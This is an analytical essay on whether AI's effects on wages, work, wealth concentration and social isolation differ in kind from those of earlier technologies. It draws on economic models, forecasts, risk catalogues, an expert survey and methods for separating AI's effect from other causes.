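Tripling the capital rescued workers when machines could do 80 percent of the tasks, but it doesn't help them when machines can do all of them. More ovens make a waiter more valuable as long as ovens can't wait at tables. If they could, adding an oven would be the same as adding another waiter. The difference-in-kind view claims that this mechanism is new. Past recoveries depended on some work that only people could do, and investment alone can't replace that.

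Korinek and Suh mostly use a version in which tasks substitute for one another less easily, and there the change can be very sudden. In one of their examples, again with ten times as much capital as labour, wages rise faster and faster until machines can do about 80 percent of the tasks. Soon afterwards they fall by about 85 percent. An economist in that economy who expected the long rise in wages to continue would have been badly wrong. The view is also hard to test early, because it predicts rising wages for most of the period of automation.

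Korinek and Suh also simulate four futures. In the first, machines take over about 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, and output and wages grow much as they have for a century. The second and third assume full automation within 20 years and within five, a range based on a 2023 estimate by Hinton. Wages collapse in both, after about three years in the faster one, and output growth eventually reaches 18 percent a year. In the fourth, AI automates many tasks at once but leaves a long tail of hard ones. Wages collapse, then start to rise again around the ninth year, once enough capital has accumulated. These simulations are illustrations rather than forecasts, and their results depend on the numbers Korinek and Suh chose.

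Even the bad cases needn't lead to poverty. If AI also automates research, machines and workers could all become more productive, and wages tied to machine productivity would rise with it. Limited supplies of land or minerals would push wages down. Korinek and Suh think both forces are likely to matter but don't try to model them together.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out the limit in terms of computing power. (He has advised the AI company Anthropic on economics since May 2025.) He assumes that AGI exists and that computing power keeps growing, and he divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy or advancing science, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work doesn't, and his examples include hospitality, literature and perhaps his own profession, academic economics.

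He proves that firms eventually automate all of the bottleneck work. After that, compute and people each add to output separately, as machines and workers did in the table, and no longer multiply each other's output. A worker earns what it would cost to replicate her work with compute. Suppose replicating every worker in a country would take 100 units of compute and the country has 300 units in its data centres. Workers then receive a quarter of national income. If the data centres grow to 9,900 units, workers receive 1 percent, although each still earns exactly what she did before. Who gets the other 99 percent depends on who owns the compute.

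Restrepo doesn't think workers as a group would earn less than they did before AGI. They could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so the wider economy would have to pay them at least as much. He notes that the argument can fail if the zone has to compete with the AGI economy for other finite resources.

Much of the difference between Restrepo's more optimistic result and Korinek and Suh's collapse comes from the starting point. Before AGI, Restrepo's economy runs on human labour alone. In the worked example, people earn a wage of 1 both with no machines at all and under full automation. In between, they earn extra because they are scarce while machines are plentiful, and full automation removes that extra pay. It may make up most of the wage in a rich country today.

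How workers fare on the way to the limit also depends on what holds automation back. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually as they can afford to, and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful and automation depends on better algorithms, the transition is what Restrepo calls jagged, and each breakthrough can eliminate an occupation's work at once. Workers whose tasks are not yet automated might then earn large premiums while others' pay falls.

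His own figures suggest the limit could be far off. He puts a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and the world's computing capacity, on a 2023 estimate, at 10^21. That would match 1,000 to 100,000 brains. This is only a rough guide, because capacity has grown since and an AI may need much less computation than a brain to do the same job.

### Comparative advantage

Many economists would object that people can keep their jobs even if AI is better at everything. Under the principle of comparative advantage, which also goes back to Ricardo, two parties gain from trade even when one of them is better at every task, because time spent on one task is time lost to another. The economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) applies this principle to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*.

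An AI system might do an hour's bookkeeping better than any human, but if the same computing time could earn $100 in drug research, a firm would have to pay at least $100 to have the AI do its books. The firm would instead hire a human bookkeeper who charges $40.

This argument holds as long as there is $100 research left to do. As companies build more data centres, they use up the most valuable opportunities first. When the best remaining use of an hour's computing is worth $10, the bookkeeper can't charge more than $10. She still has a comparative advantage and possibly a job, but the principle doesn't guarantee any particular wage.

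Restrepo makes the same point by treating AI as a very large trading partner. A large country that trades with a tiny one can make both goods instead of specialising, and its costs then set the prices. Korinek adds in Transformer that wages could fall below what people need to live on. A comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living, since horses still had one at some tasks in 1960 but their work rarely covered the cost of their feed.

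Smith claims less than the title of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* suggests. In a 2026 repost on Noahpinion, he explains that he meant well-paid work for humans was possible however good AI got, not certain, as many readers had thought. He also accepts that the argument weakens if people have to outbid AI for energy or farmland. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage*, a 2026 essay, objects that a few leftover tasks at a fraction of today's wages would be consistent with comparative advantage and still be a disaster for workers. That seems right. Comparative advantage is a weak answer to the claim that labour will lose most of its value, though it is a good answer to the claim that nobody will have a job.

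### Work that people might keep

A better objection is that people will always do some tasks. If they always keep a tenth of the tasks in the worked example, the wage falls from about 2.95 to about 1.1 with ten units of capital, returns to about 2.95 with 30, and reaches 8.7 with 100. More capital keeps raising the wage as long as those tasks remain essential and the machines' share doesn't grow. Whether the wage eventually recovers or stays down can therefore depend on whether people keep that last tenth.

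Some people expect that tenth to consist of bottlenecks, tasks that AI can't do but everything else depends on. Korinek and Suh allow for this, and say wages can rise forever if human tasks have no upper limit of complexity and automation doesn't outrun investment. But they think a limit is plausible because the brain's computing capacity is finite. Restrepo adds an economic reason to doubt that bottlenecks will last. As a bottleneck becomes scarcer and more expensive, it becomes worth using more compute to remove it.

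Fortune (2026) presented his paper as good news of a sort because he raises the possibility that AI would never automate most human work, as the work isn't important enough. But the article left out the effect on pay. Firms would leave supplementary work to people only while they do it for less than the compute would cost, so a hotel receptionist might keep her job but never again get a pay rise above inflation.

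Other tasks might stay human because customers want a human. Restrepo asks readers to imagine an AI therapist as good as the best in the world, available at any hour and never tired. He doubts that many patients would insist on a person, or that parents would refuse a better diagnosis for a sick child because it lacked a human touch. This is persuasive where people want a result, but less so where they want a person to be the one doing the task. Chess fans still watch human players although computers are far stronger, and no amount of compute would replace those players for them. Restrepo's model excludes this kind of demand because it assumes that enough compute can always make up for the missing human.

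No one knows how large that demand could become. The economist Alex Imas expects people to spend a growing share of their income on things whose value depends on who provided them. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, tentatively responds that tastes change, and estimates that television and film now take in at least 20 times as much as theatre. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society could automate but reserves for people, such as the work of priests and judges. Enough of this work would keep wages growing, but they doubt that all of it would last, because it might be hard to defend leaving trials to human judges if machines were demonstrably fairer.

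The most practical of these objections concerns physical work. Kweilin Ellingrud of the McKinsey Global Institute told Transformer that there are "huge swaths of the economy" where she doesn't expect generative AI to do even most of the work for a long time, if ever. Restrepo assumes that computers will be able to control whatever machinery is needed. If office work goes first and robots take much longer, the most likely of Korinek and Suh's four futures is the last, in which wages collapse and then recover. Former office workers would compete for jobs as plumbers and carers, and pay in those jobs could fall before robots arrived.

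### How soon it might happen

An economist can work out what AGI would do to wages without believing that AGI is imminent. Many who hold the difference-in-kind view do believe it is imminent, and they got some new support in November 2026.

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Such a researcher is, roughly, AI that an AI company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Less than three months earlier, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported that their timelines had hardly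 changed.

The main reason for the shift was a study of Anthropic by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined set of tests, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which fits the forecasters' estimate that AI's contribution makes progress 1.7 times as fast as before.

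This matters to the continuity view because Narayanan and Kapoor said self-improving AI would make their thesis more likely to be wrong. But the number is uncertain. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests were, METR got anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and at 1.1 the same arithmetic gives an AI speed-up of only 8 percent. The public version of METR's report also omits the evidence that faster growth in training compute can't explain the change, which is an important step in the argument. And most of the tests have clear goals and checkable answers, unlike a lot of paid work.

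The forecasters have tended to expect too much too soon. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had reached about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to around 75 percent. Their model had given less than a 4 percent chance to the acceleration they now infer, so either something very unlikely happened or one of the estimates is wrong. The forecast moved this far largely because of one report, so it could also move back.

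Still, the case doesn't depend on a single date. Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, points out in Transformer that AI has kept improving rapidly across many kinds of thinking and that nobody knows its limits. In 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, which is evidence against the idea that AI only repeats what people have written. Acemoglu estimated in late 2024 that AI would be ready to take over or substantially help with only about 5 percent of jobs within ten years. That now looks low as an estimate of what AI can do, though it could prove closer to how much employers use it.

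Even the November forecast falls short of the premise in Restrepo's model. It covers white-collar work and leaves out most of what a nurse or an electrician does. It also predicts only when the capability will exist, and Narayanan argues that products, habits and institutions take much longer to follow.

### Whether slow adoption makes AI normal

*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. It objects that slow adoption is a fact about institutions and doesn't show what kind of technology they are adopting. Electricity took decades to transform factories, and its effects were limited to what electricity can do. AI might take just as long to spread without reaching a similar limit.

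The essay also disputes the comparison with earlier general-purpose technologies, arguing that they gave people better tools to carry out their ideas, while AI can do some of the thinking. Grouping AI with electricity therefore assumes that they are the same kind of technology, which is the point in dispute. This objection is fair, but putting AI in its own category assumes the opposite, and the essay offers no independent way to choose between the two.

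The essay's best evidence comes from chess and bears on Narayanan's prediction that people will keep working by supervising AI. After the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, Kasparov promoted teams of a human and a computer, known as centaurs, and argued for years that they could beat any computer playing alone. According to the essay, by around 2013 the human no longer contributed anything to these teams.

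Narayanan and Kapoor consider chess a special case. They argue that humans lose at it because they are slow, but that many other fields are so unpredictable that human experts already do about as well as is possible. The essay's counterexample is predicting a protein's shape, where human methods had stalled at about 40 percent accuracy before Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90 percent. The apparent limit on prediction was a limit of human ability. This is only one field, and running a hospital is messier than folding a protein. But if supervising AI turns out like centaur chess, it could provide useful work for about 16 years, which is less than half of Irene Chang's career.

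## The case that AI amplifies old harms, and how risk catalogues sort them

The amplifier view is that AI could make familiar harms so much larger, faster or harder to reverse that they deserve separate treatment. This view doesn't depend on any of the harms being new or on AI learning to do every task, so someone can hold it and still expect most people to have jobs in 2050.

Even if a larger version of an old harm is still an old harm, as a sceptic can argue, the difference in scale arguably matters when it changes who must act. Suppose a town's job centre finds work for 200 people a month. If one insurer replaces 300 clerks with AI, the centre can place them all in six weeks. If ten insurers do the same in the same month, it needs fifteen months. Each clerk suffers the same kind of harm in both cases, but in the second the job centre can no longer deal with it alone. By the end of the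 fifteen months, many of the clerks will have used up their savings, and the town will have asked the national government for help.

But a recession would overwhelm that job centre too. Governments treat recessions as a distinct problem and fight them with central banks and emergency benefits, though few people would say that losing a job in a recession is a new kind of harm. So the argument can justify a category for mass unemployment, but it doesn't show that AI needs its own. People who hold the amplifier view also have to show that AI's contribution is large and that institutions built for other large shocks can't handle it.

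### The uniqueness debate in computer ethics

Philosophers had a similar debate about computers. In a 1985 article, James Moor argued that computers let people do things nobody has made rules for, and he called this gap a policy vacuum. Deborah Johnson's *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues* gives early examples. When businesses and universities first kept files on mainframe computers, they had no rules about who could read them. When people wrote the first software, it wasn't clear whether anyone could own it.

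Filling such a gap can be hard because people first have to agree on what the new thing is. Moor called this a conceptual muddle. Johnson asks whether an email is more like a postcard, a letter or a phone call, since the answer affects how much privacy the sender can expect. An AI companion creates a similar muddle because it shares features with a game, a diary and a friend.

Moor's idea left open whether these were new moral problems or old ones in a new form, a question philosophers came to call the uniqueness debate. The debate was difficult partly because people who thought computer ethics was unique meant different things by "unique", as *Foundational issues in information ethics* points out.

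Walter Maner (1996), in *Is Computer Ethics Unique?*, argued that some of the problems were new. He counted a problem as unique if computers were essential to it, if it exploited a property that only computers have, and if it would not have arisen without them, or at least not in its present, "highly altered form". To check, he looked for a comparable case involving another kind of machine, and concluded that the problem was unique if he found none that could guide people's moral judgement.

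One of Maner's cases is a hospital computer system in Washington, D.C., that broke down on 19 September 1989. It counted the days since the start of 1900, and that day the count reached 32,768, one more than it could store. A car's mileage counter can run out of digits too, but it returns to zero and the car keeps going. Maner knew of no other machine in which such a small fault would stop everything, so he considered the case unique to computing.

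Someone could accept all of that and still think the moral question is an old one, namely whether the hospital took enough care of its patients. Johnson takes roughly this position about computers in general. She calls the issues they raise "new species of traditional moral issues". They concern privacy, property, harm and responsibility, and she argues that people wouldn't recognise them as moral issues without some connection to such familiar ideas.

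But Johnson doesn't think old rules can simply be applied to new technology. Software was hard to fit into existing property law because it could be seen as the expression of an idea, as a process inside a machine, or as a series of mental steps that nobody should own. Lawmakers had no already correct answer to discover. She also warns that always treating a new situation like a familiar one assumes the existing rules were ideal.

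Johnson comes closest to the amplifier view when she separates what computers made possible from what they only made easier. A shop could always have recorded everything its customers bought, but it would have been difficult and expensive. Computers made it "instantaneous and effortless". She thinks that changes in how people do something often matter morally, even when they could already do it.

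Maner once believed that problems "merely aggravated" by computers deserved special status, but by 1996 he had changed his mind. If he was right, showing that AI worsens inequality isn't enough to put AI-driven inequality in its own category.

Yet some of Maner's own examples of uniqueness begin with a difference of degree. He imagines a bank programmer who moves half a cent a month from each of 100,000 accounts into his own. The programmer makes $6,000 a year, while each customer loses six cents. A clerk with a pen could have made the same transfers, but his time would have cost far more than he stole. Cheap computing makes the theft profitable. It also removes an old safeguard, the victim's complaint, because hardly any customer will notice six missing cents. That leaves the bank and its auditors to catch the thief.

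Herman Tavani, another philosopher, argued that the debate confuses unique features of a technology with unique ethical issues. *Introduction to Cyberethics* (McKinlay, 2017), a lecturer's summary of Tavani's textbook, reports that he considers it a logical fallacy to infer unique issues from unique features. The abstract of *Is Computer Ethics Unique?* comes close to making that inference when it calls some issues unique because they "inherit the unique properties of the technology". Maner would presumably answer that he also searched for analogies and found none. But the lack of an analogy in the hospital case mainly shows that computers break down in an unusual way.

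Tavani's point applies to AI as well. Unlike a television, a companion chatbot replies and remembers, but it doesn't follow that a person who withdraws into it suffers a new kind of harm. Defenders of the difference-in-kind view can answer him better, at least about work, because Korinek and Suh link an unusual feature of AI to the harm. They argue that a machine able to do every new task would stop wages from recovering as they did before. To make a similar link, defenders of the amplifier view have to name a safeguard that worked against the old harm and explain how AI's speed or low cost would disable it.

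Floridi and Sanders (2002), in *Mapping the foundationalist debate in computer ethics*, reviewed the dispute and found that none of Maner's cases was uncontroversially unique. They had expected this, since important moral problems rarely belong to only one field. But they argued that a field of study doesn't need unique problems. Environmental ethics, for example, shares its concern for life and welfare with other fields but can still differ from them in its methods or aims.

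This helps the amplifier view, because a category of risk can then consist entirely of old harms if there is a good practical reason to handle them together. That reason may be hard to find. Maner hoped that the problems of computer ethics would prove coherent enough to define a field, but admitted that after twenty years nobody had assembled "a critical mass of self-defining core issues". The cohesion test raises the same difficulty for AI's effects on wealth, work and social isolation.

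### Where catalogues put wealth, work and isolation

People who catalogue AI risks have to put each harm in a category, whatever philosophers decide. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts risks into three groups: malicious use, such as cyberattacks; malfunctions, such as unreliable answers or a loss of human control; and systemic risks. The systemic group has one section on labour markets and one on human autonomy, which covers companion apps. These harms can occur even if nobody misuses AI and it works as its makers intended, which may be why they are grouped together.

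The 2026 edition has no section on the concentration of wealth, although India's technology minister mentions concentration of power in a foreword. Its writers limited it to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, so the omission doesn't mean they thought the subject unimportant. They also dropped bias, privacy and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition had covered.

The MIT AI Risk Repository is much broader. Peter Slattery and colleagues collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and sorted most of them into 24 types. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the definitions. Entry 6.1, power centralization, covers the concentration of power and resources among those who own or can use powerful AI. Entry 6.2 covers inequality from AI automating jobs or making them worse. The two overlap a good deal. If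 an AI company's software replaces a clerk, the founder's new wealth falls under 6.1 and the clerk's lost salary under 6.2.

Loneliness has no entry, and the closest is 5.1, overreliance and unsafe use. That entry is mostly about people who depend on AI emotionally or trust it when they shouldn't, for instance in a medical emergency. Its definition ends with the claim that overreliance can "weaken social ties".

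| Effect | International AI Safety Report 2026 | MIT AI Risk Repository |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth | No section of its own | 6.1, overlapping with 6.2 |
| Work | Systemic risks: labour markets | 6.2 |
| Isolation | Systemic risks: human autonomy | Part of 5.1 |

Neither catalogue has a category for exactly these three effects. The MIT taxonomy draws on 74 earlier frameworks, so the grouping is probably uncommon, though one of the 74 could still contain it.

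A harm can have its own entry in a risk catalogue without being distinct from the harms of earlier technologies. The MIT taxonomy also has entries for fraud and environmental harm, both far older than computers. Because the entries separate AI's risks from one another, they are useful evidence against cohesion, but they can't show whether the continuity view or the amplifier view is right.

### What 272 specialists expected by 2030

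Saeri and colleagues also asked 272 specialists in AI risk how severe each of the 24 types would be over the following five years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Three rounds ran between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. The experts rated only risks they claimed to know about, except when naming their top concerns. Eighty claimed expertise in power centralization and 66 in inequality and unemployment, the study's short name for entry 6.2.

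For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, so 20 points on catastrophic meant a 20 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome. The experts did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are (business as usual), and once assuming that governments and companies make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

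Experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm from power centralization by 2030 was 18.0 percent under business as usual, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 12.1 to 24.8. With mitigation, the estimate was still 11 percent, the same as for inequality and unemployment. The estimate for competitive dynamics, the risk that AI developers or states race one another and neglect safety, fell further, from 16.6 percent to 7. Different experts rated each risk, so the comparison is rough, but they seem to have expected concentrated power to be harder to mitigate than a race.

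The experts' comments help explain why. One wrote that inequality was already deeply entrenched and that AI "may exacerbate existing inequalities", which is the amplifier view. Another pointed out that the companies developing AI are often in the best position to capture its benefits, which reinforces their lead.

Saeri and colleagues also cite an argument by Jan Kulveit and others that such a harm might be harder to reverse than in the past. Ordinary people have power partly because employers need their work, companies need their spending and states need their consent. Few British mill workers could vote in the 1830s, but the mills couldn't run without them. If AI did most of the work, strikes would lose much of their force, and people would lose one of the means they once used to improve their position.

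The amplifier view depends on AI disabling safeguards like this one. But the argument is only as strong as the assumption that AI will replace a great deal of labour, because a strike still hurts employers who need most of their staff. The claim that AI's harms will be hard to reverse therefore depends partly on the difference-in-kind view being at least half right.

### How much the percentages can show

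The study's 18 percent chance of catastrophe within five years is based on a very wide definition of catastrophe, which includes more than a million deaths, the global collapse of democracy, and a financial loss of over $100 billion. If AI cost 20 million workers $1,000 a year each for five years, the total would reach $100 billion. That would be a serious harm, but few people would consider it as bad as a million deaths. It is also unclear whether it would count as a loss if shareholders gained the same amount.

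Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind. One expert may have pictured a dictatorship and another a fall in wages. The definition of catastrophe greatly affects the estimates. Forecasting tournaments that defined catastrophe as at least 800 million deaths produced probability estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030.

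Both of the study's scenarios include AI, so the gap between 18 and 11 percent is an estimate of what mitigation could achieve. It can't show how much AI adds to a concentration of power that was happening anyway. The experts may have tried to allow for this, since the definition refers to "AI-driven" concentration, but they would have had to estimate for themselves what would have happened without AI, which is difficult even with good data. Nobody asked them about earlier technologies either, so their answers can't show whether AI makes old harms worse than its predecessors did, as the amplifier view holds. A panel in 1900 might have given an equally high figure for railways and oil.

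The panelists were also chosen for their knowledge of AI risk, not economics. They needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research on AI governance and risk. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their peers, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The economists in the Clark Center's poll were mostly unsure whether AI would raise unemployment substantially. The two groups answered different questions, so both could be right, but the economists' uncertainty is a reason not to treat the 11 percent figure as a measurement.

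The study is even less informative about isolation. Overreliance and unsafe use, the entry that mentions social ties, ranked 20th of the 24 risks in severity, but eighth when all the experts named the three risks that worried them most. The severity scale may explain some of this difference. It had ten columns for different kinds of harm, including physical harm, financial loss and privacy, but none for loneliness or the loss of relationships, so an expert who expected millions of people to become lonelier would have had trouble recording that.

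Experts in the study held the developers of general-purpose AI and governments most responsible for nearly all of the risks. But Saeri and colleagues argue that technical safeguards in a model can't solve problems caused by market structure and the distribution of income. They say those problems call for competition policy and labour protections, which existed long before AI. So if risks are categorised by who must act, concentrated wealth and lost jobs are more clearly distinct from AI's technical risks than from the harms of earlier technologies.

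### What large companies acknowledge

Companies that build or use AI rarely mention these harms in public. In a follow-up study, *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) looked for the same 24 risks in 539 documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. The sample included all of the top 100 and a random selection from the next 900. A company counted as mentioning a risk if it recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response.

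Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. Discrimination was the most commonly acknowledged risk, at 41 companies. Only 6 acknowledged overreliance, and 3 acknowledged inequality and unemployment. None acknowledged power centralization, even though 13 of them, including Alphabet and Meta, develop general-purpose AI.

This silence is weak evidence about the risks themselves. Saeri and colleagues note that companies free to choose what they report tend to cover threats to their own finances and neglect harms to other people. An insurer, for example, has a financial reason to report discrimination, because it might be sued, but little reason to report replacing its clerks, which saves it money and leaves the clerks and the state to bear the cost. A quarter of the 100 companies did acknowledge that AI could devalue human creativity, as did 67 percent of those in sectors that the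 Delphi experts considered extremely vulnerable to it. Many companies in those sectors presumably own creative work that AI can imitate, so they stand to lose too. The sample also leaves out important developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that weren't listed on a stock exchange when the researchers drew it.

Saeri and colleagues want companies to report on a standard set of AI risks, much as many now report their greenhouse gas emissions. After the United Kingdom required listed companies to publish their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8 percent relative to similar companies elsewhere in Europe. Pollution was not a new harm, so listing a harm separately in annual reports can be useful even if the harm is old. But job losses from AI are harder to report than emissions, which can be measured in tonnes, because a company would first have to work out which losses AI had caused.

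## How to separate AI's effect from other causes

Suppose an insurer has 100 claims clerks, buys an AI system, and a year later has 70. It could report that AI cost 30 jobs, but that only compares the office with its own past. Perhaps claims fell that year, or the firm was short of money and would have let some clerks go anyway. To find AI's effect, the insurer has to compare what happened with what would have happened in the same year without AI. This imagined alternative is the baseline, and the difference is the marginal effect:

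marginal effect = outcome with AI − outcome without AI

If the insurer would have shrunk to 90 clerks without AI, the marginal effect is 70 − 90, or 20 jobs lost. Nobody can observe the 90, because the insurer did use AI, so researchers have to estimate it from other occupations, other firms or earlier years.

### What "without AI" means

The answer also depends on what the insurer would have used instead of this year's AI:

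| Baseline | Clerks the insurer would have had | Jobs lost to this year's AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI and no other new software | 90 | 20 |
| Ordinary claims software | 80 | 10 |
| Last year's AI | 73 | 3 |

All three answers are correct, but to different questions. The 3 is useful to a manager deciding whether to install the new version. The 10 is probably best for the cause test, because an insurer that wanted to spend less on clerks would otherwise have bought the next best tool. Computers were taking over clerical work long before chatbots, so if we used a baseline in which firms stop buying software, we would wrongly attribute to AI losses that were coming anyway.

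People who work on AI safety have a similar debate about "marginal risk", the risk a new model adds to some baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, explain that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than total risk. But Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that developers use different baselines: human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's model.

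Updating the baseline every year can hide a large change. If each year's version of the insurer's system eliminates three more clerks' jobs than the last, no single upgrade looks serious, but after ten years 30 jobs are gone. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" effect. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers at least state whether their baseline already includes AI.

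Using a competitor's model as the baseline causes a different problem. If ten companies sell nearly identical claims systems, each can truthfully say that the insurer would otherwise have bought from one of the other nine. Each company's marginal effect is then about zero, even though the clerks lost their jobs to AI. The blog post *marginal risk is bs* calls this reasoning "yet another excuse to keep building dangerous AI systems". That criticism is fair when a company uses its near-zero marginal effect to excuse itself, but it doesn't apply to comparing a world with AI to one without it.

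Some harms have no obvious baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates what the risk would be without language models largely from how often similar events have happened, but notes that this approach doesn't work the same way for humans losing control of AI. Emotional dependence on a chatbot has a similar problem, because nobody could depend on one before chatbots existed. Loneliness and hours spent with other people are easier to compare, since researchers can measure both with or without AI.

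A marginal effect of zero can also hide a lot of harm. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes a hypothetical disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. Both have an 80 percent survival rate, but the second kills some people who would have lived without it. Likewise, if AI eliminates 500 clerks' jobs and creates 500 jobs for technicians, its effect on total employment is zero, but the clerks may be worse off.

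### Comparing exposed jobs with other jobs

A fall in insurance jobs is weak evidence of AI's effect until someone compares it with job changes elsewhere. In CFO Brew's *‘AI-related’ layoffs may not be all they appear*, Ryan Nunn, director of research at the Yale Budget Lab, says that hiring in finance and insurance has softened a little as those industries adopted AI, but that it has also softened in the broader labour market. US employers cut 6,000 jobs overall in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

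The usual way to do this is called difference-in-differences:

estimated effect = change in exposed jobs − change in unexposed jobs

Suppose employment falls from 1,000 to 900 in an occupation with high AI exposure and from 1,000 to 960 in one with low exposure. If the low-exposure occupation shows what would have happened without AI, then 40 of the 100 jobs lost in the high-exposure occupation would have been lost anyway, and AI accounts for the other 60.

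This comparison works only if the two occupations would have changed equally without AI, and there are good reasons to doubt that. In his Brookings review, Kolko points out that exposed occupations may also differ in pandemic over-hiring, ease of remote work, dependence on immigrants, and harm from tariffs. If high interest rates alone would have eliminated 80 jobs in the exposed occupation, AI eliminated 20, not 60. Researchers can check whether employment in the two occupations moved together in earlier years, but this doesn't rule out a new shock that hits only one of them.

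Measures of exposure also disagree, and the choice of employment data affects the results. Kolko contrasts two studies. The Stanford study used payroll data and found larger falls in employment among young workers in exposed occupations. Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag used a public survey and found that unemployment had risen less for workers in exposed occupations. The survey is too small to look closely at narrow age groups, so both results could be right.

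### Timing and tell-tale patterns

A cause can't come after its effect, so researchers also look at when a decline began. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that job postings fell more in occupations exposed to AI, but that this started in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Kolko reports that Morgan Frank and colleagues found something similar.

Suppose an index of job postings falls by one point a month, from 100 in January 2022 to 90 that November, when ChatGPT comes out. If it keeps falling at that pace, it will be at 78 a year later, and there will be no extra decline to attribute to AI. If it is at 70 instead, something else must have caused the other eight points of decline, and AI is one possible cause.

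The calculation assumes that the old trend would have continued. If postings would have levelled off once firms adjusted to higher interest rates, AI could explain more than eight points. The release of ChatGPT is also a poor guide to when employers changed how they work, and Kolko expects any lasting economic effect to take years to appear in the data. The early start is good evidence that chatbots did not cause the drop in 2022, but it is much weaker evidence about AI's effect in 2026, when firms have far more capable models and have had four years to reorganise around them.

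Another approach is to look for a pattern that AI would produce and its rivals would not. If AI mainly replaces what people learn from books, for example, beginners should suffer more than experienced colleagues. But any hiring slowdown hits beginners harder, so an age gap alone isn't enough. Researchers have to ask whether the gap is wider where exposure is high:

| Change in employment | Young workers | Older workers | Gap |
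|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed occupations | −12% | −2% | 10 points |
| Unexposed occupations | −5% | −1% | 4 points |

In this invented example, an ordinary slowdown might explain a gap of four points, leaving six that AI might explain. But remote work could explain those six instead, if exposed jobs are mostly ones people can do from home and beginners are hard to train at a distance. A better test would compare occupations that are equally suited to remote work but differ in AI exposure. Researchers should also say which pattern they expect before looking at the data, because someone who checks enough ages, industries and regions will probably find a pattern that fits.

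### Firms that adopt AI and people who give it up

Researchers can also compare firms that use AI with firms that don't. Suppose adopters grow from 100 workers to 104 on average, while similar firms without AI shrink from 100 to 94. It looks as though AI created ten jobs per firm.

But firms choose whether to adopt AI. A growing company with good managers may buy AI because it has money to spend, and would have hired more people anyway. Kolko warns that results from early adopters may not apply to other firms. The adopters may also have taken customers from their rivals, in which case AI caused some of the rivals' losses. Each pair of firms in the example went from 200 workers to 198, so AI could have destroyed jobs overall even though every firm that used it grew.

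Random assignment solves the problem that people choose whether to use a technology. In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay randomly chosen users to give up a technology and compare them with users who keep it. They have run such trials with Facebook and AI. Suppose 1,000 people use an AI companion and 500 of them, picked by lottery, receive $100 each to stop for a month. If those who stop spend 11 hours a week with other people and those who continue spend 10, the companion reduces time with other people by about an hour a week. The lottery makes the groups alike at the start, so smartphones, remote work or living alone can't easily explain the difference.

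Giving up an AI companion for a month is different from never having had one. Someone who drifted away from friends over two years may not win them back in four weeks. People too attached to their companion to give it up for $100 will be missing from the results. The baseline also depends on what people do instead. If they watch television every evening, the trial compares AI with television rather than with time with other people.

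### Layoffs blamed on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the layoffs that US employers announce and records the reasons they give. Employers announced 692,510 cuts from January to November 2026, 41 percent fewer than in the same months of 2025 (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). They blamed AI for 142,393 of these, or 21 percent, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news report on the figures. The number of cuts blamed on AI was 160 percent higher than a year earlier.

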